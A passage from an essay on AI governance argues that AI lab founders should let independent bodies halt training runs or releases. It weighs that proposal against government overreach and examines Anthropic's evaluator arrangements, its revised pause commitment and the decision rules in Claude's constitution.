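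Finally, founders may owe others control over the next decision. A founder who was wrong to enter the race has shown poor judgment about the kind of question his company will face again. Even a founder who judged well was deciding for people who had no say. The main objection is that whoever decides instead might judge worse. A government that wants to beat China could order a company to speed up, and officials may know less about the models than the people who build them. Kampmark also points out that small elites have developed AI in democracies as well as in authoritarian countries, so an agreement between democratic governments would not necessarily give the public much influence.

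Founders could reduce this danger by giving outsiders the power to stop a training run or a release, but not to order one. A reckless government could not then use the arrangement to make a careful company go faster, though it might have other ways to do so. The company would keep its researchers and expertise, and would lose only the ability to go ahead when an independent body thought the risk too high. A founder who says that competition distorts everyone's judgment, including his own, has good reason to want such a check.

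So far the leaders have offered less than this. Anthropic has invited in evaluators who can examine its work and report on it, but it has also replaced its earlier promise to pause with a weaker one. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues count an illegitimate seizure of power by Anthropic itself among the most catastrophic outcomes. Yet they give Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say when Claude's overseers disagree about safety. They hope to strengthen the internal safeguards on those processes and make it easier for outsiders to trust them. Amodei's proposed legislation would take some decisions away from the company, but until a legislature passes something like it, Anthropic can still overrule the evaluators it has invited in.
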